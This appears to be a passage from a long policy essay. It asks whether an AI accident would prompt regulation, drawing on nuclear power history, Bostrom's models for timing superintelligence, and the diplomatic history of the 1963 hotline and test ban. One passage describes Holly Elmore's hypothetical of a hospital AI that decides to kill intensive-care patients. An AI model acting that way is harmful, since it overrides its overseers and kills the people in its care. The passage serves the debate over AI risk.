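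- **A cyberattack on essential services** shocks people only if it disrupts their daily lives. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-east. After an attack of this kind by an AI system, companies would probably offer AI as the defence.

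The test about wanting less AI is the hardest to pass, and the nuclear cases are little help with it. No one proposed building more reactors as the remedy for Chernobyl, but AI is a general technology, so its makers can plausibly present more AI as the remedy for harm that AI has just caused.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a system capable of destroying humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. They think any disaster that people survive would come from a weaker system, and that people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease, for example, companies might blame bad users and say that smarter models would refuse to help them.

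Yudkowsky and Soares take their evidence from Covid-19. Experts had warned for years about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Some scientists suspected that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic, and even a small chance of that seemed reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Yet in August 2025 such research was continuing largely unchecked around the world. They also give an example in the other direction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who had a ban on superintelligence ready could similarly use a minor AI accident to push it through.

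The Iraq example should both encourage and worry people who favour preparation. When a policy window opens, policymakers adopt whatever proposal is ready, and the people who prepared it may have misread the problem. Companies and armies that want to move faster on AI can also prepare proposals.

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment and decides that thousands of intensive-care patients would be better off dead. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest or settled on another explanation. Elmore concludes that campaigners have to teach the public what such an event would mean before it happens, which they should be doing anyway. One reader's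 reply quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". An early failure usually looks trivial because nobody was hurt, so people who do not want to worry can treat it as a bug that somebody has fixed.

Others think the whole debate underrates people. One argument from 2026 is that no warning shot is necessary, because concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years, and especially quickly since the start of 2026. Job losses could turn voters against AI without any loss of control, and so could smaller incidents, open letters and patient explanation. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster with earlier technologies, because their own lives were not at stake. An AI that escaped human control could kill them too, so once they grasp this, they should treat the risk as they would a possible war. The precedent given is nuclear weapons, whose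 power governments understood before anyone had set one off.

That example supports only half of the argument. Governments did understand the bomb early, and most of them responded by building it. After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they spent years failing to agree on terms. A leader in personal danger may take a technology seriously and still not trust a rival enough to give it up.

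These writers agree that nobody should wait passively. They disagree about whether a usable warning will come and whether anyone needs one. Geoffrey Hinton, whose early research underlies modern AI, said in November 2026 that an AI "Chernobyl" is coming (Kennedy 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). Yudkowsky and Soares think that a clear warning may never arrive. If none does, a strategy that depends on a policy window will fail, however good the plans are.

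Stuart Russell favours a rule that would apply before any accident. He told Handelsblatt in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that companies on the way to superintelligence should have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. He admitted that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy for an aircraft. At a summit in India, he suggested setting an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, NDTV reports. A regulator could in principle apply such a rule without knowing how a system works inside, by refusing permission until the company provides the required proof. But a government would first have to adopt the rule, and the executive who spoke to Russell privately thought that only a disaster would persuade one to do so.

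Another reader of Elmore's essay suggests hoping for "windows of opportunity" of any kind, so that nobody has to hope for a disaster. He adds that someone who expects such windows might act differently from someone who expects opinion to change gradually. A campaigner who expects them would put more effort into keeping a bill up to date and staying in touch with officials who could move it quickly. Elmore agrees that public attention comes in bursts, but says that campaigners who have laid no groundwork cannot step in after a large event and expect people to believe their account of it.

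## The view that restraint after accidents goes too far

Many people think that frightened voters and officials gave up a source of clean electricity after a few nuclear accidents, and that the world lost more from this response than from the accidents. They fear that one bad AI incident would similarly lead to many new rules, and then to decades without the medicines and discoveries that better systems would have brought. This view challenges people who hope that an AI disaster will lead to regulation, because they assume that the new rules would do more good than harm.

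People who accept this argument usually assume that the accidents stopped reactor building, but American utilities were already cancelling plants before 1979. They also disagree about what to do. Some want governments to resist new rules on AI, while others want safety work now to prevent an accident and the backlash to it.

### Resisting the rules or preventing the accident

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wants governments to resist pressure for restraint. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) calls the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He recalls that in 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000. He blames the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe.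 He expects the same attitude to do more harm with AI, and describes deaths that AI could have prevented if it had not been delayed as "a form of murder".

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, made a similar argument about technology in general. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025), he said that "stagnation was a choice" and that the well-intentioned rules of the 1970s had become "an ever-tightening ratchet". By the end of 1972, the United States had 30 nuclear plants running, 55 under construction and more than 80 planned or on order. In the thirty years before Kratsios's speech, the country built three commercial reactors and closed ten. Vice President JD Vance was blunter about AI, dismissing worries about its safety as "hand-wringing", according to Tangermann in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*.

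Andreessen and Kratsios blame an attitude to risk and the rules that came from it. Neither mentions Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. Such an attitude and such rules could hold back AI even without a disaster.

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, starts from nuclear accidents instead. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it. The article warns that a disaster involving AI in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could turn the public against AI in the same way and let China pull ahead. The full text, on the website Just Security, recommends light oversight to prevent such a disaster. The government would keep its AI testing experts, whom it was reportedly planning to fire, set up a central system for reporting AI incidents, and agree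 with companies in advance on who does what in an emergency. The article opposes "heavy-handed regulations" almost as firmly as Andreessen does, but it treats an accident as the most likely cause of them.

Michael Wooldridge's comparison with the *Hindenburg* is a similar warning to companies. But airships were about to lose their passengers to aeroplanes anyway, whereas AI has no obvious substitute. This makes the public less likely to abandon AI completely, but it also means that doing so would be more harmful. In a reply to Andreessen, the economist Quiggin (2023) pointed to solar power as a substitute for nuclear. New reactors had barely kept pace with closures, he wrote, but the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar power a year, almost as much as the capacity of all existing nuclear plants. The halt in reactor building therefore does less harm now than it once did, though solar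 power was expensive for most of the halt.

Andreessen and CNAS disagree partly about what oversight can achieve. If light rules prevent a disaster, they may also prevent the much heavier rules that would follow it. But the NRC was already regulating American reactors in 1979 and did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Frightening stories from a register of AI incidents could also lead to stricter rules.

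Some people who want stricter rules for AI cite nuclear power as a model. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants releases of the most capable models to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Andreessen and Kratsios would see time-consuming planning as the problem.

### How a fright could become a lasting halt

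Anyone who blames fear for a halt lasting decades has to explain why the halt continued after the fear faded. The usual explanation starts with how easy reactor accidents are to picture, which leads people to overestimate the chance of another. This is the availability heuristic, which Cohen applies to leaders. Coal pollution does its harm gradually and rarely involves a single memorable event.

Regulators respond to accidents with new rules. Each rule may be sensible, but the rules accumulate because an official who relaxes one will be blamed if an accident follows, and will get little credit for the electricity if the change allows a new plant to be built. Critics call this a regulatory ratchet because rules tighten after each failure and rarely loosen.

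The rules raise costs, largely through delay. A company that has borrowed billions to build a reactor pays interest while it waits for permission, and if a rule changes during construction it may have to redo finished work. Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios on the One Year Anniversary* that before the American reforms of 2025, the NRC spent more than 20,000 hours on average reviewing a new reactor, and a combined licence took four to five years. Even permission to get more power out of an existing plant could take two and a half years.

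As costs rise, utilities stop ordering reactors. Suppliers close or make something else, and engineers retire without training successors. The next reactor then costs more even if no rule has changed, so loosening the rules later may not be enough to revive the industry. Kratsios said that the United States had come to depend totally on other countries for its reactor fuel.

By this point few people are left to campaign for looser rules. The companies that wanted to build plants have moved on to other work. People living near a proposed plant know why they oppose it, but the households that would have had cleaner or cheaper electricity are unaware of what they missed.

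Recent events count against this last part of the explanation. In May 2025 President Trump signed orders to speed up nuclear licensing. A year later Kratsios announced that the NRC was approving power increases and licence extensions in under a year, and had issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. He was praising his own administration, but a construction permit is a real change. A constituency had also appeared, since Kratsios listed winning the AI race with China among the reasons the country needed more power. Restrictions can therefore be loosened, although here it took 46 years after the Three Mile Island accident.

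AI would probably go through these stages differently. A reactor takes years to build and does one job, whereas companies can train a model in months and use the same chips and engineers for other work, so a pause of a few years would destroy less know-how. A ban on more capable systems would leave existing AI products in place, so it would not provoke the loud objections that users would raise if they lost those products. The people it harmed, such as patients whose disease a later system might have cured, would not know that they had lost anything.

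### What waiting costs

Worries about overshoot are more striking from the philosopher Nick Bostrom than from Andreessen, because Bostrom did much to make the dangers of superintelligence a serious subject. In 2023 he told UnHerd that the growing alarm about AI might go too far and end in a "permafrost", in which AI is so stigmatized that nobody ever fully develops it. He thought this was unlikely, and still wanted people to be slightly more concerned about AI than they were.

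In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much people alive today would lose if superintelligence were delayed. He compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation and will die fairly soon without it. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

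His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If all goes well, superintelligence keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it raises average life expectancy when:

(1 − probability of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

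That is true for any probability below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that people could expect to live 1,400 more years. If they could expect only 60, the threshold would be 33%.

In practice the choice is more often about when to build. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but 2.5% of people die each year on Bostrom's assumptions. His equations imply a simple approximate rule. Another year's wait is worthwhile only if:

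fall in the probability of extinction over that year > 2.5% × probability that a launch now would go well

Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait in the model is about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to roughly 19%. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and at 10% it is best to launch immediately. An early launch is also usually better when safety work is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk.

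Bostrom's more detailed models allow for people who care less about the distant future or who dislike gambling with their lives. These changes often lengthen the wait, but rarely by decades. Because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, he suggests moving quickly until it exists and then pausing before its full release, often for months or a few years. He adds that the models alone do not settle policy, since nobody controls the timing and a badly run pause could do harm.

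Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong objects that the paper's choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance. If only people alive now count, and only AI can save them from death, it is hardly surprising that they should accept an enormous gamble. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out future generations and says he will consider them in later work. He also cites his 2003 paper, which showed that counting them can justify even very long delays.

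### The reply that delay can be undone

Supporters of restraint reply that too little restraint is a worse mistake than too much. A society that waits too long for a technology can still build it later, as the United States is now trying to do with reactors, but nobody can correct the mistake if humanity goes extinct. They argue that when it is unclear which mistake is more likely, people should prefer the one they can undo.

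This reply also limits what we can infer from the nuclear precedent. No accident at a power station could have ended humanity, so people can judge the response to Chernobyl by comparing deaths and costs on each side. Even if that response went too far, equal caution about superintelligence might not. The reply does not support strict rules against ordinary AI accidents, such as a faulty medical system, because a society can recover from those just as it can recover from a delay.

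The reply has two weaknesses. Even if society can undo a delay, it can't bring back the people who die during it, and Bostrom's model is about those people. The reply also assumes that the delay will end.

### A break-even example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on these two points. Let one unit be the benefit that advanced AI would bring in a year. Suppose that the benefits would last 1,000 years and that everything else people value over that time is worth another 1,000 units. Extinction would then destroy 2,000 units of value. Suppose also that building AI without restraint has a 5% chance of causing extinction, and that a five-year pause would cut this to 3%.

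cost of the delay = 5 years × 1 unit a year = 5 units

gain in safety = 2% × 2,000 units = 40 units

The pause is worth eight times what it costs. It would break even if it cut the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Now suppose that only the next 40 years count. Extinction would then mean a loss of 80 units, and the gain in safety would fall to 1.6 units, less than the loss from the delay. Even a pause that removed the entire 5% risk would gain only 4 units, too little to justify a five-year delay. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree about a pause because they count different numbers of future years.

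The 1,000-year version can include the chance that the pause never ends. A permanent halt removes the danger from AI but also all 1,000 units of benefit.

| Outcome | Calculation | Expected value (units) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No restraint | 95% × 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Five-year pause that ends | 97% × 2,000 − 5 | 1,935 |
| Pause that never ends | 1,000 from everything except advanced AI | 1,000 |

Compared with no restraint, a pause that ends gains 35 units, and one that never ends loses 900. The pause therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance that it never ends exceeds about 4%. Even if a policy's benefits looked eight times as large as its downsides, a fairly small risk of permanence can make it not worth adopting.

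The greater the danger from AI, the higher the chance of a permanent ban that is worth accepting for a pause. If the risk of extinction were 30% and a pause cut it to 20%, the pause would be worthwhile unless the chance that it never ended were above about a third. If the risk were above 50%, even never building advanced AI would be better than building it without restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares, who put the risk far above that, therefore have little reason to worry about a permanent ban, while someone who puts the risk at 5% has strong reason to worry.

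### Why a pause might never end

Bostrom suggests how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Governments could find a reason to wait each time the launch date arrived, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating because the water is cold. People who are neither old nor ill also have the most to gain from waiting, so if they always hold power, each new group of leaders may prefer to leave the decision to the next.

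Bostrom expects competition to keep most pauses from becoming permanent. A company that slows down because it is ahead will start again when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if it comes from a popular movement against AI rather than a technical judgement. Bostrom thinks a strictly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. A loosely enforced ban would be easier to escape, but it would leave development to the countries least willing to cooperate.

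*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides past moratoriums into those that were quickly lifted and those that became indefinite legal bans. Scientists' voluntary halt in 1974 to recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, was one of those quickly lifted. The essay puts the chance of an indefinite AI pause at between 10% and 50%, which includes pauses that have no set end date but eventually end.

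A fixed end date would reduce the risk. Bostrom imagines the United States and China suspending large training runs for a limited period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. But a pause can end before anyone has solved the problem that prompted it. The 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, another short pause the essay cites, did not end the dispute over such research.

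## Did the Cuban Missile Crisis cause the hotline and the test ban?

There is a strong case that the Cuban Missile Crisis caused the hotline, but a weaker one that it caused the Limited Test Ban Treaty, on which much of its effect was indirect. Both agreements came soon after the crisis ended on 28 October 1962. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline within eight months and signed the treaty within ten. But each government had proposed a communication link before the crisis, and they had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958. The treaty they signed in August 1963 was also very close to a draft that the Soviet Union had rejected a year earlier.

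### The hotline

Both governments had worried for years about a war that nobody intended. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts discussed the subject in Geneva in 1958 without a firm result, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. In September 1961 Kennedy presented a disarmament programme to the United Nations under which an international commission would study, among other risks, "failure of communication". The American draft treaty of April 1962 called for "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government. A Soviet draft from March had no such provision, but Moscow added one on improving communications on 16 July, three months before the crisis.

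By the summer of 1962 both sides wanted roughly the same communications measure, but each had put it inside a plan for general and complete disarmament, under which countries would give up most of their armed forces. Neither side was close to signing such a plan, and the Soviet government would not separate the measure from the rest.

During the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev sent most of their letters through embassies, whose staff had to translate and encode them. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took about half a day to reach Kennedy. Two days later, Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Moscow radio to save time. Kennedy later thought that having time to think had mattered a great deal. *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente* (Wenger and Suri, 2000) quotes his remark that if the Soviets had had only an hour or two to act, their response would have been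 "spasmodic" and might have led to nuclear war. A faster link gives leaders more time to think because their messages arrive sooner.

On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a paper to the disarmament conference in Geneva listing several measures against accidental war, including a communications link. This time the United States said that governments could adopt the measures separately. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline memorandum on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control".

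The agreement, which FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) reproduces, sets up a direct link "for use in time of emergency" and makes each government responsible for keeping its own end working and getting messages promptly to its leader. The link carried typed messages, which a teletype machine printed at the other end, although people often call it the red telephone. According to Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace organisation, the main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a back-up radio circuit ran through Tangier.

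PNND, an international network of parliamentarians, traces the idea of a hotline back to 1954 and calls the crisis the "final, compelling impetus", which seems about right. The crisis gave both governments a reason to adopt one small measure from a stalled package. The hotline was also unusually easy to agree on, since neither side had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. Without the crisis they would probably have built a link at some point, but it is hard to see why they would have done so in 1963.

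During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the hotline to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean. The United States and the Soviet Union used it again during the war of 1973. They agreed to add satellite circuits in 1971 and fax machines in 1984.

### Fallout and the first talks

The test ban has a longer history, which starts with fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. On 28 February 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, puts its power at 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and nearly twice what the testers had expected. A military study found that such a bomb contaminated about 5,000 square miles badly enough to endanger life. Fallout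 from Bravo reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of them.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. People in many countries came to fear the fallout, especially strontium-90, a radioactive substance that gets into food. A study that American health agencies completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. President Eisenhower also worried about his country's reputation. He told his advisers in 1954, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

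In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it was halting its nuclear tests. That summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could verify a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries carried out a last set of tests in September and October, then began talks on a permanent ban.

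The talks stalled over underground tests. A distant instrument can record a tremor but may not show whether a bomb or an earthquake caused it. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government thought the inspectors would be spies.

An American mistake made this worse. Data from underground tests in late 1958 seemed to show that earthquakes that looked like small explosions were much more common than the Geneva scientists had thought, so a treaty would need more inspections. The Soviet delegation was right to challenge the new figures. The US Air Force office that produced them had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

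In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev rejected this and held out for a ban on all tests. By spring 1960 the negotiators had nevertheless agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, with a temporary moratorium on the small ones. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium to be settled at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of agreement at the summit disappeared.

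The informal halt to testing lasted until the next crisis. In the summer of 1961 Khrushchev was threatening the Western position in Berlin, and on 1 September the Soviet Union resumed testing. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) counts the moratorium as a success that ended in failure, and says that doubts about verification and domestic pressure to test had troubled the talks throughout. A Soviet diplomat told an American official that the Soviet Union was reacting partly to the more advanced American programme. He said the United States had carried out 70 tests, but the actual total was close to 200.

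On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each country would monitor with its own instruments. Khrushchev formally rejected it six days later. By then the Soviet Union had tested three times and Kennedy had ordered underground tests. "What choice did we have?" he said later. At the end of October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times as powerful as Bravo.

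Neither of these confrontations led to restraint. The U-2 affair upset a nearly finished treaty, and the Berlin crisis helped end a moratorium that all three governments had kept for almost three years. Anyone who credits the Cuban crisis with the test ban has to explain why it had a different effect.

### The offer of August 1962

In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed its own partial ban, which covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with an indefinite moratorium on underground tests and no inspections. The United States and Britain rejected it early the next year. Kennedy then approved a series of atmospheric tests over the Pacific, which ran from 25 April to 3 November 1962 and continued through the missile crisis.

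On 27 August 1962 the Americans and British presented two draft treaties. The first would have banned all tests, with some inspections but no fixed number. The second would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Soviet Union quickly rejected both.

Burr and Montford attribute Moscow's refusal of both the complete and the partial test ban to its objection to foreign inspection. But that explains only the refusal of the complete ban, because other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the open air without inspectors on site. Goodby, writing about the American arms control agency of the period, says Moscow thought the West had a technical advantage in testing underground. That better explains the refusal of the partial ban, which would have allowed underground tests. The Soviet Union was also in the middle of a test series that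 ran until December.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, saw the same advantage. In July 1962 he told Kennedy that a ban on atmospheric tests alone would let the United States go on testing underground without worrying that the Soviets were cheating.

### From the crisis to the treaty

As the crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he wanted to keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons. Kennedy replied that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger", according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department guide to its records. Glenn Seaborg chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American test programme, and kept a journal of the negotiations. In *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, he writes that trust between the two leaders began to grow when the crisis ended peacefully.

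Khrushchev had refused any inspections since late 1961, but on 19 December 1962 he told Kennedy that he would accept two or three a year. He presented this as agreement to an American offer. After talks with Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, the Soviet deputy foreign minister had believed that the United States would settle for two to four. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

The gap may look too small to sink a treaty. The usual American demand had been 20 inspections a year, enough to check about a fifth of the tremors on Soviet territory that instruments could not identify, which implies about 100 such tremors. Suppose that a government carries out five secret tests in a year and that inspectors choose their sites at random. Roughly:

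chance of finding at least one secret test = 1 − (1 − inspections ÷ 100)⁵

| Inspections a year | Chance of finding at least one of five secret tests |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 67% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 3 | 14% |

Real inspectors would have done better than this, because they would have gone to the most suspicious sites. Even a 14% risk might have been too high for a government that wanted to cheat. A Pentagon research project had also found by 1962 that there were fewer confusing tremors than the Americans had feared. Kennedy was privately willing to accept five inspections, but Khrushchev objected to having inspectors at all. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection.

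Cohen argues that fear made Khrushchev more cautious, and cites Soviet concessions in the test ban talks as evidence. The timing of the December 1962 offer fits this theory, and the offer was a real change of position, though Khrushchev withdrew it the following July.

The talks went badly that spring. Conservatives in both American parties attacked Kennedy for asking for too few inspections. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons only by testing "in all environments". Khrushchev still rejected a partial ban outright, as he had before the crisis. Six months after nearly going to war, the two countries had agreed on neither treaty.

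Kennedy and Khrushchev kept writing to each other privately, and Norman Cousins, an American editor, met Khrushchev several times in secret to help them get past their dispute over the number of inspections. They agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow, which Kennedy announced on 10 June 1963 in a speech at American University in Washington. He also called for an easing of the Cold War and said the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

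In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, Khrushchev finally accepted a ban that left out underground tests. When the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, met him in Moscow on 15 July, he withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections. Harriman reported that there was "obviously no use arguing", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The three governments then turned to the partial ban.

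The Soviet side accepted the Western draft of August 1962 except for two clauses. One allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes if the parties agreed, and the other allowed a country to leave the treaty if another country's test threatened its security. On 17 July the Americans gave up the first clause in return for the second, which they thought they needed to win over the Senate. Negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July. Ministers signed it on 5 August, only 21 days after the Moscow talks began, following nearly a decade of deliberation (ADST, *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty*, 2016).

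### What changed in Moscow

The United States had been offering a partial ban since 1959, so American policy can't explain why the Soviet Union accepted one in 1963. Wenger and Gerber's *John F. Kennedy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (1999) describes Kennedy as pursuing a test ban persistently from his first days in office. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, he had supported one since 1956. He also had a reason unrelated to Cuba, as he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s and was especially worried about China.

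Seaborg nonetheless believed that the crisis had changed Kennedy, according to the Nuclear Museum. It may well have made him more willing to give the American University speech and confront the Joint Chiefs. But Kennedy had offered the partial ban before the crisis, so Khrushchev's decision to accept it still needs explaining. Several things had changed for Khrushchev since the previous August.

| Possible cause | August 1962 | July 1963 |
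| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of nuclear war | Berlin crisis of 1961 | Cuban crisis as well |
| Relations with China | Strained | Open quarrel |
| Germany | Dispute over Berlin unsettled | Khrushchev no longer pressing it |
| Test series | Soviet and American series under way | Both finished |
| Complete test ban | Still under negotiation | Out of reach |
| Public fear of fallout | High | High |

Fear of fallout was high in both years, so it can't explain the timing on its own, but it helps explain which tests the treaty banned. Explosions in the atmosphere caused most of the fallout and the protests, and Khrushchev told the envoys that a partial ban would satisfy world opinion. A textbook that the Nuclear Museum quotes even calls the treaty "a direct response" to concern about environmental damage. But that concern had been strong for nine years, and in 1961 it did not stop the Soviet Union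 from exploding the largest bomb in history.

The end of the test series probably mattered more. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 200 tests between them in 1961 and 1962. A ban in August 1962 would have interrupted the Soviet programme, but by the next summer the Soviet Union had the results of two large series. The Americans had also learned less than some had hoped. Carl Kaysen, of the National Security Council staff, told Kennedy that the 1962 tests had produced information "of moderate importance" that was unlikely to change the strategic balance. Both governments therefore had less to lose by giving up atmospheric tests than before, although the Joint Chiefs still wanted more of them.

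Harriman thought the main reason was China. In a telegram from Moscow on 18 July, he set out "a logical theory" that Khrushchev's first concern was his struggle with the Chinese Communists for leadership of the world movement. China was determined to test its own bomb and would not sign the treaty. If most other countries signed, Khrushchev could present China as the one government standing in the way of a very popular treaty. Chinese and Soviet leaders were holding bitter talks in Moscow that month. Soviet officials gave Harriman's theory some support. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy in October that the treaty would make China's position more difficult, and Gromyko's wife had told the American ambassador much the same at a reception in July.

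The quarrel also made it easier for Khrushchev to sign the treaty. A Soviet leader who still hoped to keep China as an ally would have hesitated, because the treaty was directed partly against China. But Khrushchev does not seem to have expected it to stop the Chinese bomb. When Harriman hinted that the United States and the Soviet Union might act together against the Chinese programme, Khrushchev showed no interest and said that China would be more restrained once it had nuclear weapons.

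Wang (2020) argues that Kennedy was more interested in exploiting the split between the Soviet Union and China than in widening it, because he hoped that the Soviet Union still had enough influence to restrain China. Other historians have often said that he wanted to drive the two countries further apart.

Germany is the other main explanation. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, and West Germany feared that the Americans would make a deal without consulting it. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999), on which Wenger and Suri draw, treats the treaty as part of a wider, mostly unwritten settlement. The Soviet Union would stop threatening West Berlin, West Germany would do without nuclear weapons, and American troops would stay in West Germany to protect it. In April 1963 Khrushchev told Harriman that Berlin was no longer a source of trouble.

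Reactions in Europe fit this account. Adenauer, the West German chancellor, complained bitterly that Washington had not consulted him, and feared that the treaty would give East Germany a kind of recognition. *Time* magazine's *Cold War* reported the same worry during the negotiations. Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, thought Khrushchev should have consulted China first, but his government still gained from the treaty because the United States made West Germany join it, according to the Wilson Center. But the written treaty covered only tests and did not forbid West Germany to receive weapons from an ally.

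The missile crisis contributed to both changes. Khrushchev stopped pressing over Berlin after coming close to war over Cuba. China attacked him for backing down in Cuba, which deepened the quarrel that later made the treaty attractive. Wenger and Suri count the crisis as one of several causes. They argue that it strengthened Kennedy's and Khrushchev's sense that nuclear weapons left them few options, while the growing independence of their allies gave them a shared interest in keeping things as they were.

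The crisis probably made Khrushchev want an agreement with the United States, but it did not determine which one. He first tried for a complete ban with a few inspections, and turned to the partial ban only after that failed and relations with China broke down. A partial ban would have been quite possible without the crisis, since the Western offer would have stayed open and the test series would have ended anyway. But it might have come later, or Khrushchev might have used another confrontation over Berlin to avoid it.

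Most of the evidence about Khrushchev's motives here comes from Americans who were guessing at them. The CIA's briefing to the Joint Chiefs on 30 July listed as motives China, the spread of nuclear weapons, and a relaxation of tensions in Europe that would allow him to cut defence spending. It is hard to tell from such documents how much weight he gave each one, or how much he was still thinking about Cuba.

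Khrushchev wanted more than a test ban. In Moscow he also proposed a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, a freeze on military budgets and an agreement on troop levels in Germany. Harriman and Hailsham listened politely but kept to the test ban. Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, asks in his subtitle whether this was a missed opportunity for détente, the easing of tension between the two blocs. If fear after Cuba prompted the proposals, the crisis had created a chance for more restraint than the two sides agreed on. But the proposals also served older Soviet aims, such as Western acceptance of a divided Germany, so fear may not have been the reason for them.

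### What the treaty did to nuclear testing

Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate, and he was unlikely to get it if the Joint Chiefs testified against the treaty. On 9 July their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, had suggested looking again at whether a ban on atmospheric tests was in the American interest at all. Kennedy spoke to each of the Chiefs separately and then met them as a group on 23 July, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*. They agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, known as safeguards:

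- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests
- well-supported weapons laboratories that would go on improving the technology
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it
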